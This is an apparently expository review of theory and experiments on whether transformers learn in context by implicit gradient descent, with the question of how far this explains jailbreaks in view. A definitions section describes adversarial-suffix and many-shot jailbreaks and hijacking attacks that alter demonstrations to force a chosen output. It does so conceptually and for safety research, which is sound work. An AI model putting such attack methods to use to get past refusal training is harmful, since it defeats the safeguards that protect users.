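# How far regression models of in-context learning explain safety behaviour in language models

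## In-context learning and the regression model of it

A language model learns in context when it improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that lists two French words with their English translations, then a third French word, which the model translates. Each input shown with its answer is called a demonstration, or shot, and the input the model must answer is called the query.

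In most machine learning, a developer teaches a network a new task by collecting examples and changing the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, until its outputs on those examples improve. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that reduces the error fastest. During in-context learning the weights stay frozen, so any learning must take place in the computation that the model runs on the prompt. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists this as one reason why in-context learning is surprising. Another is that it was not apparent in smaller models and seems to emerge with scale.

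That computation is hard to identify in language models. Their training data is so broad that, as Garg and colleagues point out, it is unclear how far a model learns a new task from the demonstrations and how far it retrieves a task it already met in training. Theorists therefore train a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the transformer must apply the rule to a new input. This is the regression model of in-context learning. Its simplest versions can be analysed by hand, and they have led to the optimization view, the claim that a transformer's forward pass (the computation that takes it from prompt to output) runs a learning algorithm such as gradient descent on the demonstrations.

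Several papers use the regression model to draw conclusions about how attackers get past the safety training of real language models, and what sort of training would stop them. These conclusions might be sound, even though fitting a line is very different from declining to help with a weapon. Judging them requires knowing exactly what the regression model is, what theorists have proved about it and what it leaves out.

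### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For every token the layer computes three new vectors, by multiplying the token's vector with three learned matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. These are the token's query, key and value. (The word "query" does double duty in this field. Here it means a vector that every token has, elsewhere the unanswered input at the end of the prompt.)

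To update a token $z$, the layer takes the dot product of its query vector with the key vector of each token $z_k$ in the prompt. That gives one score per token. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$\frac{\sum_k \exp(Qz \cdot Kz_k)\, Vz_k}{\sum_k \exp(Qz \cdot Kz_k)}$$

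The layer then adds this output to the vector already at that position. Most transformers run several attention computations in parallel in each layer, and each one is called a head.

The exponentials make this formula hard to analyse, because every weight depends on every score. Much of the theory therefore uses linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and multiplies the value vectors by the raw scores. This is a significant change to the architecture, with consequences discussed below.

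### Jailbreaks, hijacking attacks and adversarial training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Two forms matter most for the theory. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds after a harmful request to make the model comply. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. Researchers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that get an answer that a judge (a person or another model) scores as harmful.

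In a hijacking attack, the attacker alters demonstrations so that the model gives a particular output the attacker has chosen. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) compares jailbreaks to untargeted attacks on image classifiers, where any wrong label will do, and hijacks to targeted ones. A hijack that forces an unsafe output is also a jailbreak.

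A hijack can be represented directly in the regression model. The attacker replaces a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, changing the input, the label or both, and succeeds if the output equals some chosen number $y_{\text{bad}}$. Applying the model to jailbreaks requires first deciding what in it represents harm, because no number is forbidden.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it answers them correctly or safely. For a language model, this might mean training it to refuse harmful requests even when they come with an attack attached. For the regression model, it means putting altered pairs into the training prompts while still scoring the output against the true answer.

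### The regression model

For each training prompt, the experimenter draws a random weight vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions, which is hidden from the transformer. The prompt contains $N$ random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with labels $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$ without a label. The right answer is $w \cdot x_q$. Training adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce the squared error of its answer, averaged over a very large number of prompts. Some versions add random noise to the labels.

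Each new prompt has a new $w$, so remembering old ones helps little. Garg and colleagues checked this with a transformer trained on 32 million weight vectors. Using the best of those vectors for a new prompt would still leave an error of around 0.2 on their normalised scale. With 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, the transformer's error was below 0.001, so it had learned a procedure for inferring the rule.

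A second attraction is that statisticians already know the best possible procedures, so a transformer's error can be compared with the error of those procedures. Without noise, and with at least $d$ demonstrations that point in different directions, least squares recovers $w$ exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian $w$, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks its answer towards zero. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which had the design of the language model GPT-2 with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, came close to least squares. Its error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations, where least squares reaches zero, and 0.0006 with 40.

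Theorists usually write the prompt as a matrix with one column per token:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero holds the place of the missing answer. This layout is a simplification, since an input and its answer normally appear in text as separate tokens. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an earlier attention layer can copy each answer into the same token as its input. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, they saw signs of this copying in the first layer, but only after they restored the softmax in that layer.

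In the notation of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, one layer of linear self-attention maps the prompt matrix to

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}$$

Here $W^{KQ}$ merges the key and query matrices, and $W^{PV}$ merges the value matrix with a final projection. The model's answer is the bottom-right entry of $f(E)$, where the prompt had its zero.

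### One layer can take one gradient step

Choose the two matrices as follows, with $I$ the $d \times d$ identity matrix and $\eta$ any positive number:

$$W^{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{PV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column of $E^\top W^{KQ} E$ contains each token's score against the query token. Because $W^{KQ}$ zeroes out the label row, the score of demonstration $i$ is $x_i \cdot x_q$.

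The value matrix $W^{PV}$ sets everything except the labels to zero, so the bottom row of $W^{PV}E$ is $\eta y_1, \dots, \eta y_N, 0$. The query token adds nothing to the sum because its value is zero.

Multiplying values by scores, adding up and dividing by $N$ gives the answer:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

In words, each demonstration contributes its label, weighted by how strongly its input points in the direction of the query.

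Now forget transformers and fit a line by gradient descent. The error of a candidate vector $v$ on the demonstrations, and the gradient of that error, are

$$L(v) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (v \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (v \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

At the starting point $v = 0$, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum y_i x_i$, so one gradient descent step of size $\eta$ gives $v_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is $v_1 \cdot x_q$, which matches the attention formula term for term.

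von Oswald and colleagues published this construction, in a slightly more general form that allows a starting point other than zero. The algebra is elementary, and it is easy to read too much into it. For one thing, the formula is not the private property of gradient descent. The same paper notes in an appendix that a single layer of this sort also performs kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by averaging known labels with weights for similarity. Its authors argue that the gradient reading earns its keep once there are several layers. They also call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI safety for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. It sounds ominous, but the inner optimizer here does nothing except fit a line to the pairs in the prompt.

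The formula's answer is linear in every label, with no limit on how much a single label can contribute. This is why, as Anwar and colleagues proved, altering one demonstration can force the simplest trained model to give any output.

### A worked example

Let the hidden vector be $w = (2, -1)$, so each label is twice the first coordinate minus the second. The query is $x_q = (2, 1)$ and the right answer is 3. The step size for the table is 1.

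| Input $x_i$ | Label $y_i$ | Score $x_i \cdot x_q$ | Label × score | Label minus fitted value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 9, and a quarter of 9 is 2.25. One step from zero gives a fitted vector of $(1.5, -0.75)$, which has the right direction but only three quarters of the right length. A step size of 4/3 corrects the length, giving a fitted vector of $(2, -1)$ and an answer of 3.

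Multiplying by 4/3 works here only because the average outer product of these four inputs, $\frac{1}{N}\sum x_i x_i^\top$, is three quarters of the identity matrix. Other inputs would need a different correction, which in general is a matrix rather than a single number. Least squares computes the right correction for each prompt, but one linear attention layer cannot, because its step size is fixed in its weights, which are the same for every prompt.

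### What training finds

The construction shows that a layer can take a gradient step, but not that training produces such a layer. Three groups settled that question for the one-layer case in 2023.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, assumed Gaussian inputs and found weights that reach the global minimum of the training loss. A layer with these weights takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. The matrix compensates for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. A plain gradient step of any size would overweight the directions with large variation.

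A global minimum is of little interest if training never gets there, and the loss is not convex, so in principle training could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does not. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), an unlimited supply of training prompts and a suitable random starting point, the layer converges to a global minimum. After training on prompts with $N$ demonstrations, its answer to a new prompt with $M$ demonstrations is

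$$\hat{y} = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ the sum of its diagonal. The bracket on the left is the gradient step from before, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, the preconditioner reduces to a single step size, $1/(1 + (d+1)/N)$. For two dimensions and four demonstrations, that is 4/7. With this step size, the worked example gives 1.29, which is further from 3 than the result of an untuned step of size 1. This is expected because training finds the step that is best on average over random prompts, and with only four random inputs a large step often overshoots badly. With 100 demonstrations per training prompt,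 the step size would be about 0.97.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, added noise to the labels and proved that every global minimum implements one step of gradient descent. When they trained on labels from nonlinear functions, such as a random neural network, the best layer still took one gradient step on a *linear* regression problem. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any richer structure in the labels. It cannot even carry out ridge regression, because that requires inverting a matrix that depends on the prompt. It is therefore generous to describe the one-layer result as the network discovering gradient descent, since one step is about the best that such a layer can express.

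Experiments agree with the theorems. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on prompts with ten demonstrations in ten dimensions and compared them with the construction on 10,000 fresh tasks. The trained and constructed layers made nearly the same predictions, and those predictions had nearly the same sensitivity to changes in the query. After a correction for scale, which the mathematics does not determine, the trained weight matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

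Zhang and colleagues show that the trained layer can handle a new prompt whose labels don't come from a linear rule: given enough demonstrations, its answer approaches that of the best linear fit. It handles rescaled inputs badly. If every demonstration input is $c$ times larger than in training, the answer is $c^2$ times too large. If the four inputs of the worked example are doubled, so that their labels double as well, the layer with step size 4/3 returns 12, while least squares still returns 3. Training the single layer on prompts with varied input scales does not fix the problem. In one case that the paper works out, its average answer is a third of the correct one. Zhang and colleagues also tested larger transformers of the GPT-2 type, which handled rescaling better but still did worse than least squares at the largest input scale.

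There is also a limit to how much longer prompts help. The error beyond that of the best linear fit falls roughly as $1/M + 1/N^2$. Adding demonstrations at test time shrinks the first term but not the second, which is fixed during training.

### What stacked layers do

Real transformers have many layers. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer updates every token, including the demonstrations. It subtracts the current fit's prediction from each label, leaving the remainders shown in the last column of the table. The next layer works on those remainders, which produces a second gradient step. In the worked example at step size 1, the second layer adds a quarter of $0.5 \cdot 2 - 0.25 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 3 + 0.75 \cdot 1$, which is 0.5625. This moves the answer from 2.25 to 2.81, and a third layer brings it to 2.95. Ahn and colleagues prove more generally that a stack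 of $L$ linear layers, with weights of a certain sparse form, takes $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

That result is again about what a stack can do. The results about what training finds are weaker than in the one-layer case. For two layers with restricted, symmetric weights, Ahn and colleagues describe a global minimum that corresponds to two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For deeper stacks, they prove only that multi-step gradient methods correspond to critical points of the training loss, meaning points where its slope is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. They also show that more than one critical point can exist, so training could in principle settle at a different one. In their experiments with three layers, training did move towards the solution the theory describes, and the loss came close to zero.

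Trained stacks do not run plain gradient descent either. The two-layer and five-layer stacks that von Oswald and colleagues trained outperformed it. A variant that the paper calls GD++ fitted them well. GD++ also transforms the inputs between steps, which makes the remaining problem easier. To match the five-layer stack, it needed separately tuned settings for every layer, ten additional numbers in all. The fit was almost perfect, but a description with more adjustable parts is easier to fit. The claim that transformers "do gradient descent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

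Theorists can prove more when all layers share weights, a design called a looped transformer. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved that with long enough prompts the global minimum of a looped linear transformer implements $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that training gets close to that minimum when the inputs vary equally in all directions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) pointed out that the error guarantee for this result was worse than what a single layer achieves in one step. It repaired the proof technique and showed that looping beats a single pass from the second loop on.

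The clearest evidence that ordinary deep transformers with softmax compute more than one gradient step was available from the start. One of the methods that Garg and colleagues compared with their 12-layer transformer estimates $w$ by averaging the products $y_i x_i$, which is the one-step formula with step size 1. The transformer did far better.

### Putting the softmax back

The linear layer is a better stand-in for softmax attention than it looks, at least in the regression setting. von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step, and gave an approximate argument that two heads can, because the second subtracts the offset that the softmax introduces in the first. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that training alone produced a similar arrangement. The heads of a one-layer softmax model divided into a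 positive and a negative group, which together approximated a gradient step with a correction for bias. These models also worked on prompts longer than those in training, where linear attention does poorly because its normalisation depends on the length.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) gives a reason to expect such agreement. If the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, softmax attention over an infinitely long prompt is exactly linear. For long finite prompts it stays close to linear throughout training, so theorems about linear attention carry over. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) extends the idea to multiple layers. Under an idealising assumption about long contexts, $K$ softmax layers approximate $K$ gradient steps. In the paper's regression experiments, the match was nearly exact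 at a few hundred demonstrations.

This all depends on prompts being long and made of independent random vectors, and the words of a conversation are far from independent. Boursier and Boyer note that softmax attention performs significantly better than linear attention in practice. The softmax is therefore less of a problem than it first appears, but only for tasks that are already regression.

### What the model leaves out

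According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the regression setting "deliberately removes language semantics". The setting is sensible for isolating an algorithm, but several of the things it removes are close to what safety questions are about.

In the regression model, an attacker can change an input by any amount in any direction, and the mathematics of robustness depends on measuring the size of these changes. Text is discrete, so an attacker who writes it must choose from a fixed set of tokens and cannot make arbitrarily small changes. There is also no obvious sense in which one suffix is twice as large a change as another.

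Prompts to language models also contain instructions. A user can state the task without demonstrations, and a developer can put a warning before a conversation. The matrix $E$ has no entries for either, since it holds only pairs and a query.

Language models also differ from the regression model in how much information they have before the first demonstration. At that point, the regression model's best prediction is zero, because every $w$ is as likely as $-w$. A language model's weights already hold a great deal of information about which answers are plausible, and the demonstrations may do little more than indicate which known task is meant. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment by Min and colleagues that supports this possibility, in which altering the labels in the demonstrations did not drastically impair in-context learning in language models. In the one-step formula, a label is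 one of the two factors in every product, so scrambling the labels would make the answer worthless.

The regression model also lacks refusal, which may be its most serious gap. A language model that refuses has had at least two kinds of training, one that made it able to answer and another that taught it not to. A jailbreak exploits the tension between them. The regression model has a single objective throughout, squared error. A theorist can add a component to represent safety training, but the conclusions then depend on the choice of component as much as on the theory of in-context learning.

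Finally, the regression model outputs a single number, whereas a language model writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the context for the next. An answer can begin with compliance and turn into a refusal, or the reverse, and the judge used to compute an attack success rate scores the whole answer.

Because of these omissions, a result proved in the regression model is a hypothesis about language models that researchers have to test on real ones. The result may still hold, since a model can leave out a great deal and be right about the part it keeps.

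### Four levels of support

Tests on language models differ a good deal in how much they establish. It helps to sort them into four levels.

1. The same qualitative pattern. The theory predicts that some quantity rises, falls or levels off, and in language models it does.
2. The same functional form, fitting better than rivals. The theory predicts a particular curve, and the measurements follow it more closely than they follow other reasonable curves.
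3. The same mechanism inside the model. Researchers examine activations or weights and find the computation that the theory describes.
4. An intervention that the theory suggested and that works for the reason given. Someone changes the training or the prompt as the theory recommends, the predicted benefit appears, and there is evidence that it came about in the way the theory describes.

The first level is easy to reach. The regression model implies that more bad examples in a prompt should do more harm, but so does almost any other account of in-context learning, including common sense. A match at this level matters mainly because a mismatch would have been strong evidence against the model.

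At the second level, testing the regression model mostly means comparing it with rival explanations, because many falling curves look alike over a short range and a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit nearly anything. Even a close match in outputs can mislead. On long prompts of the familiar kind, the trained linear layer and least squares give almost the same answers, and only rescaling the inputs shows that they are different algorithms.

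Von Oswald and colleagues reached the third level with their single layers by comparing the layers' weights directly with the constructed ones. They had only two small matrices to compare and knew in advance what to look for. Nobody can do the same by eye for a model with billions of weights, so claims at this level about such models rest on indirect measurements, and researchers have to ask what else would produce the same results.

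The fourth level matters most to anyone who wants to make a model safer, and it does not strictly require the third, because a defence can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer tries a kind of adversarial training based on a theorem, and the attack success rate drops. The theorem may be right about the cause, or any additional training on refusals might have had the same effect. The developer can only tell which by comparing the two kinds of training.

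## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

Language models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to solve prompts full of regression problems, and in-context learning is a by-product of that training. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless stated their hypothesis broadly enough to cover language models. They proposed that when transformers train on autoregressive tasks, where a model predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it, in-context learning consists of gradient-based optimization of an inner loss. The forward pass constructs this loss from the data in the prompt.

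They expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process, and they thought it unreasonable to attribute the flexibility of large transformers to gradient descent on linear models. They addressed this with the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token on its own. If an MLP comes before the attention layer, attention can fit a line to the MLP's features instead of the raw inputs. In a small test on sine waves, a transformer of this kind closely matched a network whose output layer took one gradient step. This makes the gradient descent hypothesis more believable for language models, but also harder to refute, because good enough features could account for nearly all of the model's performance.

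Researchers have since tested two different claims under the same name. The small-model claim is that the forward pass fits a small model, such as a line, that exists only in the activations. The fine-tuning claim is that demonstrations change a language model's behaviour in the way that further training the model's own weights on them would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that "gradient descent" means incompatible things in the two claims. The gradient for a line has a simple formula, whereas the gradient for a language model has to be computed back through all its layers. Evidence against the fine-tuning claim therefore mostly does not count against the small-model claim.

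### Attention written as a weight update

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the fine-tuning claim, starting from an older piece of algebra. Take a linear layer with weights $W_0$ and train it by gradient descent on inputs $x_i$. Each example adds an outer product $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights. Here $e_i$ is the error signal, the gradient of the loss at the layer's output multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer returns

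$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with scores $x_i \cdot x$ multiplying the vectors $e_i$. Dai and colleagues ran the algebra backwards. Without the softmax, and with $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value of each demonstration token, attention for a query vector $q$ gives

$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

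where $W_{\text{zero}}$ collects the contribution of the rest of the prompt. The demonstrations act like a change to a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The argument is weakest where it treats the value vector $v_i$ as the error signal $e_i$. An error signal measures how wrong the layer was on an example, and a small step along it reduces a loss. A value vector is just the value matrix's output for a token. The two coincide in the one-layer regression construction because the value is the label (times a constant), and a fit that starts at zero has an error equal to the label. No such argument covers a language model. The algebra shows that the update has the form of a gradient step, but it does not guarantee that the value vectors act as error signals. Dai and colleagues present this step as an analogy,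 and they list the missing softmax among their limitations.

### Similarity inside two GPT models

They therefore looked for a resemblance in practice, using two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Each model received up to 32 demonstrations, either in its prompt or as training data. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned with a single pass through the demonstrations, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only the key and value matrices.

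Of the questions that each model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 86% correctly when the demonstrations were in the prompt instead, and the larger model 89%. Dai and colleagues also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of each attention layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. In the smaller model, attention within the query text was more similar to that of the fine-tuned model (0.44) than to that of the original (0.34). The rankings of the demonstration tokens under the two methods had a correlation of about 0.2.

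The 86% is less impressive than it looks because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt. With demonstrations, its average over the six tasks was 75.5%, so it did only about ten points better on the questions that fine-tuning had fixed than on questions in general. The gap of almost 19 points between fine-tuning and in-context learning on SST-2 would also be odd if the two procedures were the same.

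Dai and colleagues also tried an intervention, which could in principle be stronger evidence than any similarity score. Momentum is a standard improvement to gradient descent that averages over past gradients. They changed attention to include a similar average over past values, and trained two models of 350 million weights, one with the change and one without. As they predicted, average accuracy at in-context learning was higher with the change, at 54.7% compared with 51.9%. But the change also makes recent tokens count for more, which they acknowledge was already known to help language models, and this alone could explain the gain.

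### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with a missing control, a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn in context, so if prompting and fine-tuning still change it in similar ways, the similarity must come from something other than a learned algorithm.

Deutch and colleagues also corrected the measurements. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting the original output. After scaling, the original no longer cancels out and leaves a shared component in both differences. Deutch and colleagues calculate that two unrelated random changes, if large enough, can then reach a similarity of 0.25, higher than either of the published averages. Without the scaling, the average similarity for the trained 1.3-billion-weight model dropped from 0.19 to 0.10. They also compared the changes that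 the two methods cause in attention weights, rather than the weights themselves, as Dai and colleagues had done.

The table shows the corrected similarities between prompting and fine-tuning on the five tasks for which they tested untrained networks.

| Task | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
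| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained network scores about as high as the trained one on attention outputs. The trained network scores higher on attention weights for SST-5 and, less clearly, for Subj, so there may be some real resemblance to fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence that GPT fine-tunes itself.

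A structural difference also casts doubt on the fine-tuning claim. Fine-tuning propagates the error back from the model's output, so the update to an early layer depends on the layers above it, whereas in a forward pass an early layer has no access to later ones. Deutch and colleagues built a variant of gradient descent that respects this restriction. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, scores that prediction and updates only that layer. The average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights. These similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that they rose because the variant makes larger updates.

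### LLaMA-7B behaves differently when fine-tuned

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) challenges both claims. Its most important objection is that the regression transformers are trained on exactly the kind of prompt they are later given, unlike language models, which are trained to predict text. The regression results therefore show that a transformer can learn to run gradient descent, but they do not establish that learning to predict text leads it to do so.

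Shen and colleagues calculate that at LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, and rotating the space of token vectors gives matrices that perform the same computation with hardly any zeros.

The paper's main experiment tested LLaMA-7B on four classification tasks, with one to eight demonstrations. It compared the model's ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning for 200 passes over the same demonstrations. To approximate the small-model claim, the researchers also tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the network or near the top. Prompting and fine-tuning consistently agreed less than two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order.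 On a news-topic task, the gap was about as large in a model with 1.5 billion weights as in LLaMA-7B.

Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations also produced poor classifiers. Accuracy was 42% on news topics and 49% on SST-2, which has only two labels. With 512 examples, it rose to 69% and 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, which limits what the comparison can show. The fine-tuning made two hundred passes over the eight examples, whereas a stack of layers could take only a few gradient steps. Updating one of LLaMA's value matrices also differs from fitting a line in the activations. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis and note that they could not search every part of the network for an inner model.

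### The order of the demonstrations

Gradient descent on a full set of examples sums their gradients, so the order of the examples does not matter. Shen and colleagues prove that any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must be exactly as sensitive to order. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight news-topic demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

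Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters in fine-tuning if the model is trained on one example after another, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues tested optimizers that work through the examples in small batches, and prompting was still more sensitive to order. However, sensitivity fell as fine-tuning went on, and they measured it only every 20 passes through the examples. After 20 passes, the effect of the original order has had plenty of time to fade, so a single pass would have been a fairer comparison.

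The sensitivity may come from the architecture rather than the learning algorithm. Most language models have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. To study the mask's effect, Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, rearranged the parts of multiple-choice questions, though they did not shuffle demonstrations. Across 21 models with a causal mask, accuracy was 14.7 points lower on average when the passage came after the question and options than when it came before them. Models without the mask lost almost no accuracy. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but stopped the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69% to 42%.

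A causal mask would make even the gradient-descent construction depend on order. In the worked example from the previous section, with step size 1, one layer gives 2.25 in any order, because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration. The second layer works on what remains of each label after the first layer's correction, and a masked first layer corrects each label using only the demonstrations up to that point. Two masked layers therefore give 3.19 in the table's order, but 2.94 if the second and third demonstrations are swapped. Order sensitivity rules out exact gradient descent on the full set of demonstrations, but a model with a causal mask could still be running something close to it.

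### What a model can conclude from each

We can also compare the two kinds of learning by what each lets a model infer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For those in the test, the name always came before the description in the dataset, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt was close to perfect. Prompting also did much better on syllogisms about invented words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."

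The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning varied. In a dataset with 110 interrelated categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusions. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, prompting helped very little. Fine-tuning could also match or beat prompting when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw inferences from the data in context and added those inferences to the training set.

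If a prompt acted like fine-tuning on its contents, a model should be able to draw the same conclusions from the same contents either way, so these results are strong evidence against the fine-tuning claim. They don't settle the small-model claim, because a linear model fitted to features that already represent a relation in both directions could handle reversals. The prompts also mostly contained facts, whereas the regression model is given inputs paired with answers. Still, the results give safety researchers reason to be wary of using a model's response to fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations to predict its response to the same demonstrations in a prompt.

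### An exact weight change

Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax to write attention as a weight update. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an exact version that works for any kind of attention, by moving the update to the MLP that follows it. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. Define

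$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = W a_C$. The MLP with changed weights and no context therefore computes exactly what the original computes with the context. This proves the simplest case, and it requires only that $a$ is not zero. The change has rank one, meaning that it is the outer product of two vectors, and it is the smallest change that satisfies the equality. Real transformer blocks also add the attention output to their input, so they need a second correction to a bias vector.

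In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to every position in the prompt and to later blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to current architectures and tested it on Gemma 3, a Google language model. The main prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With the weight changes and no prompt, Gemma produced nearly the same probabilities at each step as it did with the prompt.

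That prompt contains no demonstrations, which suggests that the identity implies little about learning. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Calculating $\Delta W$ requires already knowing $a_C$, so the formula describes the effect of the context after the fact. The change also depends on the query, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it for every token. A regression fit, by contrast, produces one rule for all queries.

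Dherin and colleagues also show that as a prompt grows token by token, the successive weight changes take the form of gradient descent. They are candid that this part is pure algebra. Suppose the weights move from $W_i$ to $W_i + G_i$, for any reason at all. That is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\operatorname{tr}(G_i^\top W)$$

because the gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$. One could describe any walk through a city as a descent in the same way, by imagining that the ground tilts at every step towards wherever the walker goes next. The loss is defined by the step that it is meant to explain. It changes with each token, and since it is linear, it has no minimum to reach (unless the step is zero).

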